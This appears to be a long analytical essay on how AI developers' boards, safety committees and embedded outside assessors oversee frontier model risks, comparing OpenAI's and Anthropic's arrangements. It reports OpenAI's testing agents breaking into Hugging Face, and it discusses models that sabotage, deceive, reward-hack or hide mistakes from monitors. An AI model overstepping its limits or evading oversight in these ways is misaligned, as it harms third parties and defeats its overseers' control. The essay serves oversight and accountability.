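Auditors who see only written procedures can tell the board whether a test was well designed, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to tell whether the staff ran it as designed. Professional standards allow auditors with restricted access to give "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance". A director who sees "limited assurance" should ask what the company withheld and why.

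The board then receives a list of findings, each with a rating, its likely consequences, a recommendation, management's response and the name of whoever has to fix it. In one sample finding, the company had deleted records of suspicious conversations before anyone could investigate them.

Schuett would also have auditors report when they find nothing wrong. This seems useful because a board that hears nothing about the biology tests can't tell whether the auditors approved of them or never looked. He would have the head of audit raise an unacceptable risk with senior management first, and go to the board if that doesn't resolve it. A deadline of a few days would keep that conversation from continuing past the launch.

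### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its first members (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to supervise his own decisions until he left the committee that September (Morris, 2024).

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs OpenAI's safety committee. According to an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), the committee had four members in November 2025 and could halt the release of a model it found unsafe. Kolter said it considers risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Regulators in California and Delaware had just made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with OpenAI over its new corporate structure,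 which made his role more important.

Under that structure, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety practices across both organisations. Directors of a charity should find it easier to refuse a profitable launch than directors who answer to investors. However, the Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI Group, so delaying a launch could reduce its funds for charitable work. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, which may make it harder for the Foundation to oppose the company.

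The power to halt a release is stronger than anything in the accord, but the committee can use it only if it knows about the safety problems. When Altman left the committee, OpenAI said that the company's leaders would brief it on safety tests before major releases. If the committee hears about the tests only from these briefings, it depends on the people it may have to overrule. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who values control tells such a committee nothing. A real chief executive would probably have to give the briefing, but could leave out the testers' doubts.

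Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have influence without refusing anything, since managers who expect hard questions may fix a problem beforehand, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a committee that approves everything. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee examined each year, how many it delayed and how often it asked for further tests, without revealing anything dangerous.

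This power matters most for models like GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so. OpenAI means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

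Two days would be far too short for a serious review, but OpenAI had warned some weeks earlier that the model might be Critical, so the committee could have started then. The company accepted an unwelcome test result when it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. It still had to judge whether the new protections were good enough, and the staff who wanted to launch had more room for a convenient answer on that harder question. The committee therefore needed to review the protections as well as the "Critical" label.

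CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also covers OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision could have come from executives or from the committee. If executives made it, it is evidence that management can act on bad news, but if the committee had to insist, it is evidence that the committee can block a release and that management would otherwise have launched the model.

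The committee gained a technical expert when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, so he had no part in clearing that model as a committee member. Axios also reported that he was joining the boards of both organisations. More precisely, according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

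As an observer, Christiano can compare what executives tell the company's directors with what they tell the safety committee, and he knows enough to ask about elicitation. He is a former employee and may know and like some of the people whose work he reviews, though the Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He is keeping his government position but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

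### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives its executives more of the decision. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from July 2026, describes how a risk report moves through the company:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
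3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust is a body outside the company's management that can elect some of Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it, but they receive the internal comments along with the report. If a tester objects that the team stopped too early, the directors can read the objection even if the executives rejected it. This is an advantage over a presentation by management, although the drafters can also use the comments to revise the report before the board and the trust receive it.

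The executives can approve the report alone unless what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. In that case, the board and the trust must approve it too. In this kind of analysis, Anthropic argues that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks.

A stricter rule makes sense here, because "our rivals are doing it anyway" is a convenient argument for a company that wants to launch. But the rule doesn't cover every convenient argument. If the executives conclude that a model isn't dangerous, they don't need to mention rivals or get the board's approval, so a mistaken finding of low risk would get less scrutiny than an honest admission that the risk is high.

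Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than one for each model release. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Its own staff decide whether the difference is significant, so a motivated reasoner could avoid the extra work by judging that the new model is only slightly better.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has had to brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These powers partly address the problem of a client choosing its own auditor, but the trustees will ask for a review only if they have some reason to suspect a report. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the directors consider the report, but the comments may arrive later, because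 reviewers can receive the report up to a week after the board does and are asked to respond within 30 days.

Ordinary employees at Anthropic provide another check, because someone who ran a test will notice if the risk report describes it wrongly. At least 200 of them must receive the final report without redactions, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with very few. Until July 2026 all regular staff were entitled to the full text, but Anthropic restricted access because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

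Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a director. The company promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

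The board gets a quarterly update on all of these complaints, including those the company found baseless, and prompt notice when the company confirms a complaint that involves a material safety risk. A serious complaint that is still under investigation could therefore take up to three months to reach the directors. Sending a director a copy of each complaint on the day it arrives would prevent this delay, though directors would also see some complaints that turn out to be misunderstandings.

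Including baseless complaints in the quarterly update is a good idea. If 12 employees complained and the company dismissed every complaint, the directors can ask why. They couldn't ask if they heard only about confirmed breaches.

Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it hires an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside party doesn't judge whether the conclusions were right, so it could confirm that the board received the internal comments without asking whether the executives should have listened to them.

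The substance matters too, as an earlier internal review at Anthropic shows. In October 2024 the company disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best answer. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but it was judging the importance of its own mistake. An internal audit team answering to the board could have repeated a few of the tests with the missing techniques.

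In the same month, Anthropic gave up on having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. Approving every technical detail would be a poor use of directors' time, but they could still approve the list of dangers to test for and the results that would stop a launch, which change less often.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees management's safety decisions | A committee of the Foundation's board | The company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
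| Power over releases | Can halt a release | Must approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Chief executive's role | Left the committee in 2024 | Approves risk reports with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Promised information | Briefings by company leaders before major releases | The risk report, the executives' decision and internal comments, after approval |

OpenAI's committee has more formal power, but Anthropic's directors have a better guarantee of seeing staff disagreement. A company could combine the two if, before the chief executive decides, it sent the report and the comments to a committee that can halt the release.

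Schuett found that the Google and Meta corporate groups, by contrast, already seemed to have internal audit teams. But a team that knows how to check accounts or privacy rules may not know how to check whether a model can design a virus. A parent company's audit team also doesn't help much if its audit plan leaves out the AI laboratory. Google's 2025 safety framework relied on internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, to review the company's response when a model reached a warning level. These councils can provide expertise that auditors lack, but their members are employees. The audit team could examine whether the councils ever reject a response plan.

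Other companies may soon join Google and Meta, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Auditors can check a company against such a framework, but only if its promises are specific enough for them to tell whether the company has broken one.

### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive well before it had a safety committee. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

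One of them, Helen Toner, explained her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. She also said they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The journalist Keach Hagey reported more specific examples in 2025. By her account, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the evidence, she found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director learned of the test from an employee in a corridor after a long board meeting. A company can't rely on such chance encounters to keep its board informed.

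In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors, at their request, while he was its chief scientist and a director. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever had kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said that much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

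The memo reached the directors without going through the chief executive, as a direct reporting line should allow. But it relied heavily on one colleague's account, and nobody independent had checked it. An internal audit team could have compared the claims with the safety panel's records and interviewed the people involved. That might have given the directors either a better case to present to employees or a reason not to dismiss Altman.

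OpenAI's reply relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor, by then the board's chair, repeated that conclusion in response to Toner's interview.

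The reply doesn't directly contradict Toner, because WilmerHale's conclusion concerns the directors' reasons and her claim concerns the accuracy of what they were told. Directors could dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believed him, without thinking that any particular product was unsafe. The short summary doesn't show what the lawyers concluded about each example. The full findings went to the new board, which had an interest in moving on from the dispute.

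The dispute also shows that the directors' right to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough, because employees and investors could make it too hard to use. The power to delay one release until someone repeats a test is easier to use, because it threatens fewer people's jobs and shares.

### Finding out before telling the board

A reporting line can also fail because nobody at the company has noticed the problem. From 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, the agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

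An auditor judging how well a company handled such an incident would want to know when an employee first suspected the company's models, when senior executives heard and when the directors did. A long delay before anyone suspected the models points to poor monitoring. If executives knew for days before telling the board, better monitoring won't solve the problem. The auditor should take these times from messages and logs where possible, because people may sincerely remember acting sooner than they did.

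### Can part-time directors judge technical findings?

One objection to all of these arrangements is that most directors can't tell whether an alarming score comes from a dangerous model or a broken test. If the testers and the executives disagree, a part-time director with a background in finance may believe whoever sounds more confident, and executives usually have more practice speaking to boards.

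The usual reply is that directors who don't understand a finding can hire someone who does. Schuett includes this in internal audit's work, and says its budget could pay for outside experts to attack a model or review the company's procedures. Anthropic's trust can now request an outside review too. If testers thought a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and management attributed the result to a software fault, the directors could pay a third party to look for the fault and rerun the test.

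This reply is convincing only if the directors can choose the expert and have time to wait for the answer. An expert whom management recommends may share management's view. The directors also need to ask a question specific enough for an expert to settle, such as "Does the result change if you fix this fault and allow 20 attempts?" A broad question like "Is this model safe?" is likely to get a vague answer.

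Experts on the board help choose the question, and Kolter and Christiano can probably do this better than most directors. But if the other members always defer to them, the committee's judgement becomes that of one or two people. The experts may also share assumptions with the testers, because both come from the same small field.

Directors without technical training can still ask whether the testers reran reassuring results as often as alarming ones, when the company chose its threshold, and which of the testers' objections the final report left out. Answering these questions sensibly doesn't require much mathematics, and an evasive answer is a good reason to call in an expert.

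A committee that starts looking for experts a week before a launch will probably end up with people whom management already knows. It would do better to agree terms in advance with a few specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model testing, and to have its own budget to pay them.

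## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Outside specialists need access to the evidence behind a risk report to check it thoroughly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors, outsiders who work on a developer's premises with access to its internal systems. The agreements differ widely in what the assessors may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

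### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. METR (2025) noted that the public version contained much of the evidence, such as test results and observations of released models' behavior. METR also had its own estimates of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic chose to share.

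Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. It also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which someone with only the public version can't do. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. Keeping both reviews on record makes it harder for a developer to correct a report quietly and then cite only the later review.

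In May 2026 METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the risk from automated research, which could speed up the development of more capable AI until safeguards can't keep pace. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

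METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. A model that can't replace a junior researcher might still let every researcher do twice as much. METR stood by its verdict in an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

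The public wording fairly described the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Someone who read only that version would have mistaken a very close call for a clear result. METR could point this out because it had both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. The delay made it much less useful as an early warning, because Anthropic had meanwhile finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

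### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On the same day, METR published the results of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

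METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The finding was uncomfortable for Anthropic because its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her post on this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

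Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic did not change the main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

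The missing evidence matters because the headline figure depends on judgement. From test scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers who can't see the rest of the evidence have to take METR's choice of "about two" partly on trust.

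Interviews and polls alone would not have settled the matter. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. One person's productivity isn't the same as a company's overall progress, but the gap between 12 and 2 shows why an assessor needs data as well as opinions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many matched his own.

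McCandlish's argument is reasonable but also convenient, since the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals. He acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell how much of it would have helped a competitor. Anthropic could show the deleted evidence to a second assessor bound by the same duty of secrecy, who could then say publicly whether METR's conclusions followed from it.

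### Six days to investigate an attack

METR had far less time at OpenAI that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

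METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all. Three people working eight hours a day on site for six days have a total of 144 hours, about an eighth of that time.

The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Such errors probably affect findings about why participants joined an attack more than counts of how many did, since counting is fairly mechanical and working out reasons requires judgement.

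Assessors can measure this weakness by rereading a random sample themselves. If they checked 300 randomly chosen AI summaries and found no serious mistake, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the summaries contained one. If they found 30 mistakes, they would know to treat the analysis with caution. Checking a sample takes time, but much less than reading everything.

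The investigators had no fees at stake. METR accepts no compensation for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR also announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can pay its staff without developers' money. It still depends on developers for access, and OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits.

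The public already knew about the attack. Despite these limits, the investigation revealed its scale, and the account came from people OpenAI did not employ.

### Two promises in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should slow down so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded assessors whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes him as promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

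Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an assessor might need so much access. Outside assessors used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and the danger depends partly on things nobody can test from outside, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model. Apollo assesses AI models for a living and hoped to become an embedded assessor itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

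The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, to protect their trade secrets. This dispute is hard to avoid because a company's training methods may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of how dangerous its next model will be. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessors disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

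### The terms compared

Three of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The following tables draw on news reports, the announcements by Apollo and Transluce, and OpenAI's post as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

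| Agreement | Staff and duration | Access | Payment | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; length unclear | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | None | Anthropic chose METR; approval of individuals unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Agreed questions, models and periods; includes code, training data and checkpoints | Unclear | OpenAI chose Apollo; approval of individuals unclear |
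| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Checkpoints and records from one very large training run | None, under METR's general policy | OpenAI chose METR; approval of individuals unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Number unclear; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, records and safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI approves each person |
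| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | OpenAI chose Goodfire; approval of individuals unclear |

The second table covers what the assessors can hear from staff and what they can pass on.

| Agreement | Contact with employees | Redaction rights | Publication | Who gets the unredacted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute a redaction in public | Needs no approval | Unclear |
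| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models | The Safety and Security Committee |
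| OpenAI and Goodfire | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Unclear | Goodfire publishes findings as it goes | Unclear |

Anthropic's terms with METR come closest to what the two chief executives promised. The six METR employees have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic had broader redaction rights over the November assessment, covering any non-public information, and McCandlish described that work as separate from the new programme. The assessment therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic would remove under the new programme's narrower rights.

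The exclusion for legally privileged material could be broad, because companies often investigate accidents through their lawyers, which can make the results privileged. If Anthropic did this after a serious incident, METR might be unable to read the most candid account of what went wrong.

METR's access is also exceptional at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of assessor. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic can therefore stop SecureBio from publishing its findings on the danger that many capability thresholds were written to catch, although it says it will consider giving SecureBio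 more freedom after the review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its criteria for assessors, and an assessor should not hold shares in the company it evaluates. But the developer still picks the assessor in all five agreements. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a reform that stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

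### Transluce's route to the safety committee

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains most clearly how an assessor could reach a company's directors. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

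If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or a redaction, Transluce first speaks to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the group of OpenAI Foundation directors who can halt a release. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly.

The committee also gets the complete, unredacted findings, so it depends much less on executives for information. If OpenAI deletes a paragraph from the public report, the directors can still read it and ask why it was deleted.

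The public learns less than the committee, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model regularly deceived its testers, the committee would learn this, but the public report could cover only released models and might be reassuring about all of them. The restriction covers the models that outsiders know least about, which included GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved its release. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping details of unreleased products from its rivals, but it could do so and still let Transluce publish its conclusion about an unnamed model without describing how the model works.

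The timing could also weaken direct reporting to the board. OpenAI receives the public report before its release, and Transluce's announcement gives no date by which the directors must have the full version. Executives could therefore read the findings well before the directors do, unless both receive them at the same time.

### Narrow questions and approved interviewees

NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that OpenAI's assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four really seem able to talk to employees. When an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who is afraid of their manager would gain little by approaching Apollo.

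Von Arx also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. Chat messages are more likely than formal documents to show who disagreed with a decision and how worried they were. They can also show whether staff reran a test because they suspected a fault or because they disliked the score. Without the chat or free access to staff, an assessor can only ask about problems it already suspects.

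According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones considers the programme far from independent because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the assessors' own announcements confirm most of the restrictions it criticises. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

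Anthropic's critics complain more about the number of assessors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that big banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, so some things will go unreviewed.

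Six people can still learn a lot if they choose their questions well. METR reached its conclusions about the pace of research with fewer than three full-time staff in eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's six people will have about 100 person-weeks if they work full-time. The risk is that readers will treat a narrow assessment as a verdict on the whole company. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more optimistic in the same article, calling Anthropic's decision exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

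The companies reply that some secrets are dangerous as well as valuable. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, so it shares that information with assessors, who can then publish reasoned conclusions. Assessors can also leak information. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to make assessors work on company laptops, as METR does at Anthropic, but not a reason for companies to choose which employees assessors may interview.

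OpenAI also defends the arrangement as only a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman did not present his September promise as a pilot, though a pilot is a sensible way to find practical problems. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked its announcement to the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman pledged, and did not mention the pledge. He is still glad that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

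### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees will talk frankly to assessors only if they think it is safe. Between the promise and the contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

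Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and denied leaking any. Wang warned that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

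OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company said it remained committed to outside assessors and agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, which asked it to keep working with them.

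Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss in public, and the researchers may sincerely not know what it was. But Wang's warning could come true either way, because someone at OpenAI deciding whether to tell an assessor about a bad test result knows that the company's main contact with METR lost his job, but not exactly why.

The Indian Express reports that the letter was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, while KJZZ reports that it was addressed to OpenAI's safety leadership. The committee would be the better body to investigate the dispute. It could have someone outside management compare the evidence of misconduct with the written rules, and tell staff whether the dismissals were justified without revealing the secrets involved. A clear written rule about what employees may tell assessors would also protect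 both careful employees and the company.

An advantage of OpenAI's approved lists is that the employees on them know they are allowed to talk. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's staff like colleagues should produce franker conversations, as long as employees don't get into trouble for speaking as openly as they would to a colleague.

### Where an unwelcome finding would go

An assessor might discover an unreleased model hiding its mistakes from the staff who monitor it, and an engineer might say their manager ignored a warning about this.

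At Anthropic, METR could publish both facts without asking permission. Anthropic could delete details in the narrow categories, and METR could object publicly. METR's conclusion would very probably reach the public unaltered, though some of the evidence might not. Anthropic's directors could read the published report, but it is unclear whether they would get the full text, or get it before executives could respond. Anthropic could easily fix this by having METR send its unredacted report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

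Apollo could publish its conclusion about the model, because OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still redact the evidence, and readers would then have to decide how far to trust Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo could publish the engineer's story only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so. Apollo does not appear to have a direct way to report to the directors.

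Transluce has the best channel for reporting to the board, since the Safety and Security Committee would receive all its findings. Its channel to the public is poor because the published report could not include anything about an internal-only model.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is too vague to judge. METR would set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which gives it a good chance of finding something unwelcome. But OpenAI wrote only that the two "intend" to conduct the assessments, and the access and safety arrangements are still described in general terms. METR's record suggests that it would at least disclose any important redactions.

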